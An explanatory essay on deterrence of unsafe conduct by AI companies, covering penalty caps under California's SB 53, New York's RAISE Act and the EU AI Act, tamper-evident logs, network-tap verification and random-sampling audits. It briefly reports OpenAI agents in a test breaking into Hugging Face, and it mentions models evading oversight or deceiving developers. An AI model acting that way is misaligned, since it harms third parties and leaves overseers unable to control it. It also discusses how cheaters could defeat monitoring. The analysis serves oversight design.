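# Does Raising the Probability of Detection Deter Unsafe Behavior by AI Companies?

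## Deterrence, verifiable logs and the companies they would cover

Deterrence means preventing breaches by making potential offenders expect a penalty. Governments use it against burglary, tax evasion and pollution, and they have begun to use it, at least in part, to make companies careful with advanced artificial intelligence. It works only if someone is likely to notice a breach. Breaches are hard to notice in AI because much of what matters for safety happens on a company's own computers, before the public sees a product or without the public ever seeing one. Some proposals would therefore make companies keep records that nobody can secretly alter. These proposals depend on companies behaving better when they expect to be caught. Whether companies do so is mostly an empirical question, and other industries have tried enough versions of the idea to provide evidence.

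In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR reported in August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In mid-November he sued, alleging in the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. No court has yet ruled on the allegation. Whether such allegations are true depends on what happened inside the company, so judging them depends largely on which records exist and how far anyone can trust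 them.

Most of what follows depends on three laws. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and imposes heavier duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also requires a transparency report with each new model and reports of serious incidents to the state, and it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and, according to the law firm Davis Polk, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but it allows 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The EU AI Act covers deployers, importers and distributors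 as well as developers, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It bans some practices and sets duties such as human oversight and record-keeping for "high-risk" systems, though a July 2026 amendment postponed many of those duties until December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

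The two American laws rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that under the Californian design, companies devise their own risk practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the expertise, while government bodies gain the power to check. The provisions for checking are weaker than this description suggests. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 lost its requirement for independent audits, due to start in 2030, as a concession to opponents. Large developers must still describe how they approach the use of outside assessors and how far such assessors took part, but on its face the law does not require them to hire any.

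These laws also have little bearing on deployers, the companies and public bodies that use AI in their own work. SB 53 "focuses primarily on the development of frontier models", according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The state rules may not last, either. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

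### What deterrence means

The vocabulary comes from the study of crime. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, traces it to the Enlightenment writers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, who distinguished the certainty, severity and speed of punishment. Certainty is the probability that a penalty follows a breach, severity is the size of the penalty, and speed is how soon the penalty follows. Nagin notes that theorists have given speed much less attention, partly because its effect is ambiguous. An offender may prefer to get a prison term over with, but always benefits from delaying a fine.

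Nagin breaks the certainty of punishment into a series of conditional probabilities: apprehension, prosecution given apprehension, conviction, and sanction. He sees no reason why equal improvements at each stage should deter equally. For an AI company, the stages reduce to two: someone has to find the breach, and then an authority has to penalize it. A tamper-proof record directly helps with finding the breach. It may also make the breach easier to penalize by providing proof, but it cannot make an authority willing to prosecute.

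Detection deters nobody unless something unpleasant follows. Nagin illustrates this with an experiment on unpaid court fines, in which the near-certain prospect of even a short time in jail pushed people to pay. The experimenters called the effect the "miracle of the cells" rather than the miracle of certainty. Nagin thinks this wording is telling, because the consequence can be mild but must be unpleasant enough to matter. It also need not come from a court. An arrest by itself can bring censure from family and loss of standing, which may be far worse than the legal penalty. A company can face similar reactions from customers, staff and investors, though later evidence has to settle how much they care.

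General deterrence is the effect of a threatened penalty on everyone who might break the rule, while specific deterrence is the effect of an actual penalty on the party that suffered it. If California won its case and OpenAI became more careful as a result, that would be specific deterrence; the same change at Google would be general deterrence. Nagin is sceptical that prison achieves specific deterrence, because the research he reviews finds that imprisonment leaves reoffending unchanged or slightly raises it. That result does not automatically apply to fined companies, which are very different from released prisoners.

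Both kinds of deterrence depend on the risk a company believes it faces, and the true risk matters only as far as it shapes that belief. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) says that longer sentences deter so little partly because offenders know hardly anything about the sanctions for particular crimes. Companies presumably know more about the sanctions, because they employ lawyers who read the penalty clauses, but they have to guess the chance of discovery. A secret inspection programme will not deter a firm that has never heard of it, and a log that no regulator reads may deter a firm only until it finds out.

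Changing the belief may still not be enough to change behavior. Nagin cites a study of young American men who raised their estimate of the chance of being jailed for car theft by 5.2 percentage points on average when they reached the age at which adult courts take over. The study found no convincing evidence that they offended less.

### The basic condition

The standard formal treatment of deterrence is the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968. It treats lawbreaking as an ordinary choice, in which a person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. The model is easy to apply to firms because it doesn't assume that offenders have a special criminal character.

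Write $g$ for the gain from a breach, meaning whatever the company saves or earns by it, including time won over rivals. Write $F$ for the size of the penalty and $p$ for the probability of having to pay it. Suppose the company keeps the gain either way. Then a breach is worth $g$ if no penalty comes and $g - F$ if one does, and on average

$$(1-p)\,g + p\,(g-F) = g - pF.$$

Compliance brings neither the gain nor the penalty. So a company that only counts costs complies when

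$$pF > g.$$

The left side is the expected penalty. The probability $p$ is the product $d \times s$, where $d$ is the probability that someone finds the breach and $s$ is the probability that a penalty follows if they do.

The simplest argument for logging is that it can make a breach unprofitable by raising the chance of discovery. Suppose a developer could save $2 million by skipping a safety assessment it has promised, and the penalty is $10 million. Outsiders have a 50% chance of finding out, and the regulator penalizes 30% of the breaches it learns of. Then $p$ is 0.15 and the expected penalty is $1.5 million, so the company gains by skipping the assessment. If a log raises the chance of discovery to 90%, the expected penalty rises to $2.7 million and the company does the assessment.

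Small changes can remove this deterrent. If the regulator penalizes only 10% of the breaches it finds, even perfect detection yields an expected penalty of $1 million, and the company still skips the assessment. If the penalty is $1 million, the most that New York's law allows for a first violation, no probability of detection is high enough, because even a certain penalty would be only half the gain from the breach. Becker's method for reducing offences almost at will combines a probability close to one with a punishment that exceeds the gain. Delay also weakens deterrence. If the $10 million falls due three years later and the company discounts the future at 10% a year, the expected penalty shrinks from $2.7 million to about $2.03 million, barely above the gain.

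In this arithmetic a 10% rise in $p$ has the same effect as a 10% rise in $F$, which Becker shows is true only for someone indifferent to risk. A party that likes risk responds more to the probability of punishment, and one that dislikes risk responds more to the size of the penalty. Becker therefore infers that criminals, on balance, like risk, because the old courtroom wisdom is that likely punishment deters better than harsh punishment. Whether AI companies like risk is unknown, though firms racing one another to release models don't seem especially averse to it.

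The formula is crude. Its weakest input is probably $g$, because nobody outside a lab knows what a three-week lead over a rival is worth, and the lab may not know either.

### What makes a log verifiable

Most software keeps logs, which are time-stamped records of what a program did. For an AI system, these might include the model version, the request it received, the outside tools it used, the result of a safety filter and the name of the employee who approved an action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls for an unbroken chain of such records from the source data through the system's inferences and recommendations to the decision, the action and its effect, with an entry for every handoff between AI agents. This standard covers what to record, but not whether the record can be changed later. An ordinary log is stored on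 the company's own machines, where an administrator with the right password can edit a line or delete a week of entries.

A verifiable log is a record that an outsider can check for later changes and gaps. The usual construction relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of fixed length, such that nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same string. The system feeds each new entry $e_n$ into the function together with the string from the entry before:

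$$c_n = H(c_{n-1}, e_n).$$

If the company changes entry 500, every string from the 500th onward changes too. At fixed times, such as every hour, the company sends the latest string to a regulator or another outsider. This string, called a commitment, reveals almost nothing about the entries, so trade secrets stay inside the company, but the company can't later alter those entries without changing the string. When the regulator later asks for entries, it recomputes the strings and compares them with the ones it already holds. It can do this for a sample without reading everything. Numbered entries and a fixed timetable also reveal gaps in the log.

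The protection starts only when an entry is committed. A company can still write a false entry, and the check will pass. It can also run a model on machines not connected to the logging system, in which case the log will pass the check but contain no record of that run.

### Four kinds of unsafe conduct

How much a log would help depends on the breach, and the breaches that a safety rule might target differ a good deal.

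Running a set of tests on a model takes computing time and generates many log entries, so an inspector who knows from the developer's safety framework which tests it promised can check whether those entries exist. Missing entries suggest that the developer skipped the assessment, but the less the log covers, the weaker that evidence is. A poor assessment is harder to detect than a skipped one, because one with too few attempts or careless prompting produces much the same entries as a careful assessment.

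Releasing or using a model without the promised safeguards is the easiest breach to see in a log. A log can show which filter ran on which request, whether the monitor was on, and when an AI agent had access to the internet. It can also show this for models used only inside the company. This matters because, under SB 53, large developers are expected to manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its own oversight. The log has to record the state of the safeguards, because a file containing only the model's outputs would miss most of this information.

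An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers leaves a record of its commands and connections, but the log won't record a decision made in a meeting to hide the break-in. To detect the concealment, an outsider must compare the log with the incidents the company reported, then show that the law required a report. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident covers certain events that cause death or injury, catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage), and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody could fall outside all of these, and the company would then breach no reporting duty by staying silent. Where a duty does apply, a log can establish when the reporting deadline began to run by showing when an alert reached an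 engineer.

The remaining kind of unsafe behavior is by deployers, such as a bank, hospital or public agency that switches off human oversight or keeps no records. If the log includes approvals, an outsider can spot actions that lack one and approvals made two seconds apart, but can't tell a careful reviewer from one who waits a minute and reads nothing. If the deployer keeps no records, the outsider has no log to inspect and must learn from another source, perhaps the developer's billing data, that the system was running at all.

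### Three views of what is missing

People who disagree about logging rules mostly disagree about which term keeps $pF > g$ from holding at present, or about whether companies reason this way at all.

The detection-first view holds that the weak term is $d$. On this view, companies cut corners on safety because nobody outside can see them do it, and better records would change that. The consequences-first view holds that the weak terms are $s$ and $F$, because plenty of breaches already come to light and little happens afterwards. The cooperation-first view holds that companies comply mainly for reasons other than fear of penalties, such as their engineers' professional standards, their reputation and their working relations with regulators, and that many breaches come from confusion or overload rather than calculation.

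The disagreement between the first two views depends partly on whether public exposure harms a company by itself. If customers and investors punish a company as soon as its breach becomes public, then raising $d$ brings its own penalty and the official fine hardly matters. If they don't react, a log without enforcement records breaches but doesn't deter them. The cooperation-first view differs from both on the log's purpose. A record that helps a company's own staff find their mistakes could improve conduct without any penalty, but staff could start writing less down if the same record were kept as evidence for a prosecutor.

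## The case for detection first

The most careful argument for detection comes from people who design ways to check AI agreements between hostile governments. They argue that a company hiding a breach must conceal it from every check for as long as anyone keeps checking, while the checker has to find it only once. If they are right, and the company fears discovery, a regulator can manage with a record it trusts and the right to inspect random parts of it, without having to watch everything or make cheating impossible.

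### The covert adversary

The idea comes from cryptography. Sometimes several parties want to compute a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without showing one another their private data. Cryptographers used to design for one of two kinds of cheater. A semi-honest party follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives, while a malicious party may do anything at all. Protection against semi-honest parties is efficient but weak, and protection against malicious ones was so inefficient that hardly any practical methods existed. In 2007, Aumann and Lindell proposed a kind of cheater between these two in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*.

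A covert adversary is willing to break any rule but doesn't want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell thought this described much of business and politics, where nobody can presume honesty but companies and institutions "cannot afford the embarrassment, loss of reputation, and negative press" of exposure. They didn't assume that such parties avoid discovery at any price. A party may weigh the risk against the benefit, so the definition includes a number for the risk, the deterrence factor $\varepsilon$, which lies between 0 and 1. Leaving out a technical error term, it requires that

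$$\Pr[\text{detection}] \ge \varepsilon \times \Pr[\text{successful cheating}].$$

The right side includes the probability of cheating because a party that cheats in one run out of a hundred can't be caught in half of all runs.

Their own protocol shows why detection takes less work than prevention. One party has to send the other a scrambled version of the program they will run together, and it could send a rigged one. It therefore has to send two copies, and the receiver picks one at random to inspect. If one copy is rigged, the receiver has a one-in-two chance of discovering it, and using ten copies raises the chance to nine in ten. The least demanding version takes only about twice as much work as protection against semi-honest parties. The tradeoff is that a party that cheats without being caught may learn the other's secrets, and the definition guarantees only a fair chance of catching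 it.

In the terms used earlier, $\varepsilon$ is a lower bound on $d$, the probability that someone finds the breach. The mathematics does not include a penalty, but *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) does. It states that deterrence requires the likelihood of detection times the loss from getting caught to exceed the expected gain. This is nearly $pF > g$, but it assumes that detection itself brings the loss and so omits $s$, the probability that a penalty follows. That may be reasonable between rival states, because exposure can end a treaty, but a company caught by a regulator can still hope that the regulator does nothing.

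Cryptographers have worked on part of this gap. In the basic model, an honest party that detects cheating can't prove it to a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model so that detection also produces a certificate, which the honest party can publish without revealing its own data and which nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. The paper predicts that fear of public humiliation or legal trouble would then make even a small deterrence factor sufficient. That prediction is a guess about human behavior, which the proofs don't cover. But the certificate would still be useful to a regulator, because it raises $s$ as well as $d$. Similarly, if a company signs a commitment and later produces a record that doesn't match it, any court can confirm the mismatch by repeating the calculation.

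### From the network cable to the verdict

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published the working paper in June 2026 to get criticism from other specialists. He wrote it for an arms-control agreement between rival states and assumes the worst of both sides, including that governments conspire with all their domestic companies. A state regulating a company has an easier job, since it can issue subpoenas and question staff. The design is still worth following in detail because it addresses a weakness of the simple hash-chained log, where the company's own software writes the entries and can write false ones or none.

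It begins with network taps, devices on the cables that connect a group of AI servers, which can be as small as a few hundred chips, to the outside world. A tap copies everything that crosses the cable, including users' requests, the model's answers, files and staff logins, without interpreting it. Its logic is fixed in the hardware, so an attacker has almost nothing to break into. Because the tap makes the record, a company can't keep a job out of the record by not logging it.

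The tap then computes a hash of each batch of traffic and sends only these hashes, the commitments, to the verifier (the regulator or foreign government doing the checking). The company keeps the traffic and receives an exact copy of what the tap sent, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that no business secrets left with them. The company also writes a manifest, a list that matches ranges of hashes to jobs. For example, one range might belong to an answer to a customer and the next to a file download. Later steps test whether the manifest is accurate.

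At any later time, the verifier can choose hashes at random and challenge the company to produce the data behind them. The company doesn't know in advance which hashes the verifier will choose, just as the sender in Aumann and Lindell's protocol doesn't know which copy the receiver will pick. If the data is missing or doesn't produce the committed hash, the company fails the challenge.

The data goes into a sealed set of computers inside the company's own building, not to the verifier. The computers connect to the outside only through a few controlled links. Cankaya recommends at least three separate clusters, one trusted by the company, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster reassembles the job and runs it again with the model and settings the company declared. If the company declared an approved model but used another, the rerun should give a different result. Screening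 software, possibly including AI inspectors, then looks for breaches, such as training disguised as ordinary use or a forbidden application. The clusters compare their verdicts and release one only if they agree. If they find no problems, the verifier may learn only which hashes passed.

The rerun is difficult because computers round off when they add long lists of numbers. The result depends slightly on the order of addition, which varies with the chip, the software and the number of requests processed together. The company therefore has to record these details so that the clusters can reproduce the arithmetic exactly. Otherwise, small unexplained differences would cause disputes, and a cheater could hide information in them.

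The verifier can also recheck old commitments with newer tools. Cankaya argues that a company may be able to fool any single screening method, but it also has to guess what software written years later will detect. The asymmetry depends largely on this rechecking, because even a single breach has to escape detection every time the data is examined. Rechecking works only while the company retains the data, and late penalties deter less.

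Applied to companies, the design would work best against concealed incidents. An AI agent that breaks into another firm's servers has to send traffic out, and a tap on that link would capture the traffic whether or not anyone at the company reported the break-in. The design would work reasonably well against missing safeguards if the filter or monitor leaves some trace in the traffic or in a rerun. Like a simpler log, it can't show whether a safety assessment was careful or poor. Cankaya similarly describes checking whether a model is on an approved list as mechanical, but says that approving a new model or deciding whether its outputs amount to forbidden use takes judgement.

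*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) specifies a tap of this sort and claims even less for it. The tap provides "raw evidence of compute use", and the paper leaves others to decide which jobs to allow and whether declared jobs comply. It also sets aside the problem of undeclared computers.

Cankaya concedes that attackers have an advantage too. Although they would still have to defeat every layer of the real system on each attempt, a well-funded cheater could first build a replica of the monitoring equipment, practise on it in secret and then try only the methods that had worked reliably.

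### Earlier designs and the state of construction

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, had already described the AI developer as a covert adversary, and he had domestic regulation in mind as well as treaties. He noted that regulators can impose civil and criminal penalties and often require firms to keep records. In his system, each chip's built-in software would, at random moments, save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory and store a hash of it on the chip. If the timing were predictable, the company could swap in a harmless model just before each copy. The company would keep a transcript of each training run, containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then examine a random selection of chips and require the company to show which training run had produced each stored hash.

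Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine. If a rule limited training runs to about $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, close to the threshold in California's SB 53, inspectors could examine about 60 chips a year at a company with 100,000 H100-type chips and have a 90% chance of catching a run of twice the limit within 30 days of its end. A run that large needs thousands of chips for a year, so even a small sample is likely to include one of them. If the limit were the size of GPT-3, a model from 2020, inspectors would need to make more than 24,000 chip examinations a year at the same company. He also estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of $10^{25}$ operations across ten million chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

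The main difficulty with Shavit's scheme was that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. An owner with unlimited physical access can defeat such features anyway, so Shavit wanted inspectors to look for signs of tampering. Cankaya's taps avoid this problem because they don't require changes to the AI chips. They also cover the everyday use of models, whereas Shavit's scheme was designed for training. Training is harder for the taps to monitor because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data, so the taps must either surround the whole cluster or handle the much faster links inside it.

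Work from 2025 falls between these two designs and was fairly optimistic. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, using narrow-purpose hardware in the data centers and a separate, mutually verified center for confidential checks. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) listed "difficult to falsify" audit trails as one of four routes to verification. It also said that outsiders could verify, already or soon, whether developers comply with safety evaluation and mitigation protocols, including those they had announced voluntarily. Such compliance is the closest thing in this literature to what the Californian and New York laws require of companies.

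Some of the parts needed for detection exist. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which has to keep time-stamped evidence for legal audits, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to tap and record its network traffic, according to Cankaya's working paper. Cankaya's separate note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps at the edge of an AI data center have an upfront cost below 0.01% of the facility's cost. In summer 2026, the hardware firm Amodo was building a pilot that combines taps with reruns on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

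The complete system is still a design. Cankaya knew of no commercial tap that hashes traffic the way he needs, and nobody had built the hardwired version of the device that strips hidden signals from the traffic. The documentation of *Fides*, an open-source software testbed, reports that Amodo's own review of the necessary engineering rated four strands of work as active and most of the others as not started or not on track. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written in July 2026 by a blogger who had recommended grants to groups building the technology, expected the technology to take one or two years. The think tank IFP recommends that an American consortium build a fully verifiable data center, which suggests that none exists yet. Researchers also haven't settled on a single architecture. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how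 well a permitted computation predicts each output, and using the part it fails to predict as an upper limit on how much information a cheater could have smuggled out.

A regulator that wanted tamper-evident logs today could therefore have only the simple hash-chained kind. The kind that catches false entries will take longer.

### How much a random check finds

No regulator could examine every job that a large AI company runs, so detection depends on sampling. Suppose a company logs 10,000 jobs, 20 of them break a rule, and an inspector checks 500 chosen at random. Each rule-breaking job has a 5% chance of landing in the sample and a 95% chance of escaping. All 20 escape with a probability of about $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, so the inspector checks at least one of them with a probability of about 64%. More generally, if $k$ of $N$ jobs break the rule, the inspector checks $n$, and each check recognizes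 a breach with probability $q$, then

$$d \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{qn}{N}\right)^{k}.$$

The result changes a great deal with the number of breaches and the quality of the check:

| Jobs logged | Jobs that break the rule | Jobs checked | Breaches the check recognizes | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 500 | all | 64% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 500 | all | 10% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 500 | half | 40% |
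| 10 million | 20,000 | 500 | all | 63% |
| 10 million | 20 | 500 | all | 0.1% |

Sampling attracts designers because, as the fourth row shows, 500 checks work about as well for a thousand times as many jobs if the share of bad jobs stays the same. Cankaya calculates that 300 checks have a 95% chance of exposing a company that breaks the rule in 1% of its jobs, whatever the total. But a random sample is very unlikely to catch any of the twenty breaches among ten million jobs in the last row, even though one of them could be the job that mattered.

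Rarer breaches also require larger samples. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 20 bad jobs in 10,000, an inspector must check about 1,400. With only two bad jobs, the number rises to nearly 7,800, so sampling saves little work over checking every job. Random checks suit conduct that a company repeats many times, such as serving customers without a promised filter. For a single skipped assessment, it works better to check directly whether the assessment was done.

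In the earlier example of the skipped assessment, a 64% chance of detection produces an expected penalty of $1.92 million, just short of the $2 million gain. Two independent audits of this quality would raise the chance of detection to about 87% and the expected penalty to $2.6 million, more than the gain.

A cheater must evade detection every time, so repeated audits raise the chance of catching one. *Fides* tested this in a simulation where a device slipped one hidden training step into each period of otherwise legitimate work. A single audit had a roughly 46% chance of catching the device, and the paper's model put the chance of catching it within ten periods above 99.7%. In the simulation, the audits caught it in the third period.

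Chances multiply like this only if each audit has a fresh chance to catch what earlier ones missed. If the screening software can't recognize a certain trick, it will miss it in every audit, and a company that has found the trick can keep using it. Re-examination with newer tools is the best available remedy, but it works only if those tools can recognize the trick. A company that breaks a rule once and then stops also faces fewer audits that could catch it than one that continues, unless inspectors keep drawing new samples from the period when it broke the rule.

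### When the company has done nothing wrong

The condition $pF > g$ assumes that a company which keeps the rule pays nothing. Checks make mistakes, however, and some will count against honest companies. Let $p_{\text{cheat}}$ be the probability of a penalty for a company that breaks the rule and $p_{\text{honest}}$ the probability for one that keeps it. Breaking the rule is then worth $g - p_{\text{cheat}}F$ on average, and keeping it is worth $-p_{\text{honest}}F$. A company that only counts costs complies when

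$$(p_{\text{cheat}} - p_{\text{honest}})\,F > g.$$

So deterrence depends on how much more likely a company is to be penalized if it breaks the rules than if it complies. If a regulator fines everyone, companies have no reason to comply. In the example of the skipped assessment, good logging raised the chance of a penalty to 27%, which was enough to deter. But if honest companies also face a 9% chance of the same penalty, skipping the assessment adds only $1.8 million to the expected penalty, and the breach is profitable again.

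A larger penalty can restore the inequality, but it also exposes honest firms to larger fines imposed by mistake. This matters most where participation is voluntary. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a draft posted on an internet forum, uses a simple model in which a developer can stay outside the scheme. It finds that a fine above a certain level drives honest developers away if they fear paying it by mistake. A company can't opt out of a state law as easily, but it can lobby against it.

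An audit made up of many checks is more likely to raise a false alarm than the error rate of a single check suggests. Suppose one check in a thousand reports a mismatch when nothing is wrong. An inspector who makes 500 checks will then falsely flag an honest company at least once in 39% of audits. The company with 20 bad jobs in 10,000 will get at least one flag, true or false, in about 78%. If every flag led to a penalty, the bad jobs would raise the company's chance of a penalty by 39 percentage points, compared with 64 if checks never erred, so false alarms would remove about two-fifths of the deterrent.

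The regulator could ignore the first two mismatches in each audit and act only on a third. It would then act against honest companies in about 1% of audits, but against the cheating company in only about 19%, and the difference would shrink to less than 18 percentage points. Ignoring mismatches this way protects honest companies mostly by letting cheating ones go unpunished, so a regulator has to find out what caused a mismatch.

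Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A check can fail because a company tried to cheat, because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or because screening software misjudged an unusual case, and the failure alone doesn't show which. A company has less to fear if it knows it can pass off a discovered breach as a malfunction. But if the verifier treats every malfunction as a breach, the agreement won't last. Cankaya cites the confident and mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence.

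Repeating the check solves only part of the problem. An error in the checking equipment will probably disappear on the second attempt, but an error from the original job is part of the committed record and will produce a mismatch every time. A repeated mismatch could therefore come from either a lie or an accident.

Aumann and Lindell's model avoids the difficulty by definition. They require every protocol to be "detection accurate", which means that an honest party has practically no chance of being named as a cheat. They considered this crucial, because otherwise any party caught cheating could blame an anomaly in the protocol. An honest party can save its work to disk and resume after a crash, so they thought it highly suspicious if a machine failed beyond recovery, and lost its disk too, at the critical moment. A regulator could likewise require backups and treat an unexplained gap in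 the records as a breach in itself, but it can't rule out faulty computations by definition.

Cankaya replies that engineers would test the system before use to learn which false alarms it typically produces and why. The two sides would also agree in advance on a procedure for unresolved mismatches. After each one, the company would have to disclose more and submit to closer investigation, until the evidence pointed to either a technical error or malice. He doesn't specify the steps, calling the matter partly political and outside the paper's scope, and asks readers how to design a procedure that would satisfy both parties.

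Such a procedure seems easier to write for a company and its regulator than for two nuclear powers. The regulator might start by rerunning the job on different machines, then check neighboring records and the server's maintenance history, and finally examine source code and conduct sworn interviews. It could also compare mismatches across many audits, since cheating should cluster in the jobs where it saves the company money or time, while hardware faults should be scattered over all sorts of jobs. Every step takes some staff time from the regulator and requires the company to give up some secrecy, and the last steps need someone with the legal power to compel cooperation.

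## The case for consequences first

If the regulator proves that a developer skipped a safety assessment it had promised, the developer owes at most $1 million for the violation under California's law. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $1 million every eight minutes. People who put consequences first can therefore doubt that such a fine would change a company's plans, even if they accept everything cryptographers say about catching cheaters.

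The argument for putting consequences first is that the expected penalty equals the probability of detection multiplied by the size of the fine, so a trivial fine keeps it trivial however likely detection is. In 1975 the sociologist Ernest van den Haag wrote that "neither certainty nor severity of punishment can substitute for the other". Mendes and McDonald quote this line in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, where they defend severity against studies that find it has little effect.

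By the same multiplication, a log adds more to the expected penalty when the fine is larger. In the earlier example of the skipped assessment, better records raised the expected penalty by 12% of the fine. The log therefore adds $120,000 if the fine is $1 million, which is less than a minute of Anthropic's revenue, and $240 million if the fine is $2 billion.

### What the laws allow

The penalty clause of the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, California Business and Professions Code, 2025) applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident owes nothing under it. Large developers can be penalized for not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited false statement, not reporting an incident, or not following their own safety framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney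 general can sue for it.

*Violations*, in the New York General Business Law, lists the same four failures. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and it gives private parties no right to sue over a violation.

Both states began with maximum penalties ten times as high. California lawmakers cut theirs from $10 million to $1 million, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according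 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million.

Neither state's penalty clause explains how to count violations, and the count could matter as much as the cap. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleges OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times by releasing models without the risk ratings its framework promises. OpenAI told the magazine it was confident that it had complied. If a court agreed with the Midas Project and counted one violation for each of three releases, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million. If the court counted one for each of the framework's four risk categories in each release, the maximum would be $12 million. To make a breach worth $50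 million to a company unprofitable, a court would have to find more than fifty violations and impose the full penalty for each.

The EU's fines can be much larger. Under *Article 101* of the amended AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models (models usable for many tasks, like those behind chatbots) up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the company and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A longer breach can bring a larger fine because the Commission considers duration, but the article leaves unclear whether several infringements can each bring a separate fine up to the cap.

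These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). Under the EU AI Act's *Chapter XII*, deployers face the same penalty of 3% or €15 million for neglecting their duties, though many of those duties are still postponed. The two American penalty clauses don't apply to deployers.

### A breach worth $50 million

$50 million is a reasonable guess at what a large lab could gain from a breach. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter. If a new model raised that by 5%, releasing it a week early would add about $65 million in revenue.

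One capped fine under SB 53 can't deter a breach worth $50 million, even if discovery and punishment are certain. A fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, and it would deter the same breach once the chance of a penalty passed about 2.5%. A regulator could reach that level by finding one breach in ten and fining a little over a quarter of those it found.

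The cap is not yet $2 billion, however, because it depends on the preceding year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*), so a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million. The company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*), so the cap on a fine imposed in 2027 will be at least $1 billion.

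| Penalty | Maximum | Chance of a penalty needed to deter a $50 million breach |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | cannot deter |
| RAISE Act, one later violation | $3 million | cannot deter |
| RAISE Act before the cut, one later violation | $30 million | cannot deter |
| EU, on Anthropic's 2025 revenue | $138 million | 36% |
| EU, on its revenue for January to September 2026 | $1 billion | 5% |
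| EU, on a full year at the third-quarter rate | $2 billion | 2.5% |

The last rows overstate the EU's deterrent because they assume that the Commission imposes the maximum fine, while Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate. If the Commission imposed a twentieth of a $2 billion maximum, a breach would be profitable unless the chance of a penalty was at least about 50%, and detection would again matter a great deal. The table therefore supports the consequences-first view most firmly for the two American laws, where even the maximum penalty is too small to deter a breach.

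### Racing and the gain from a breach

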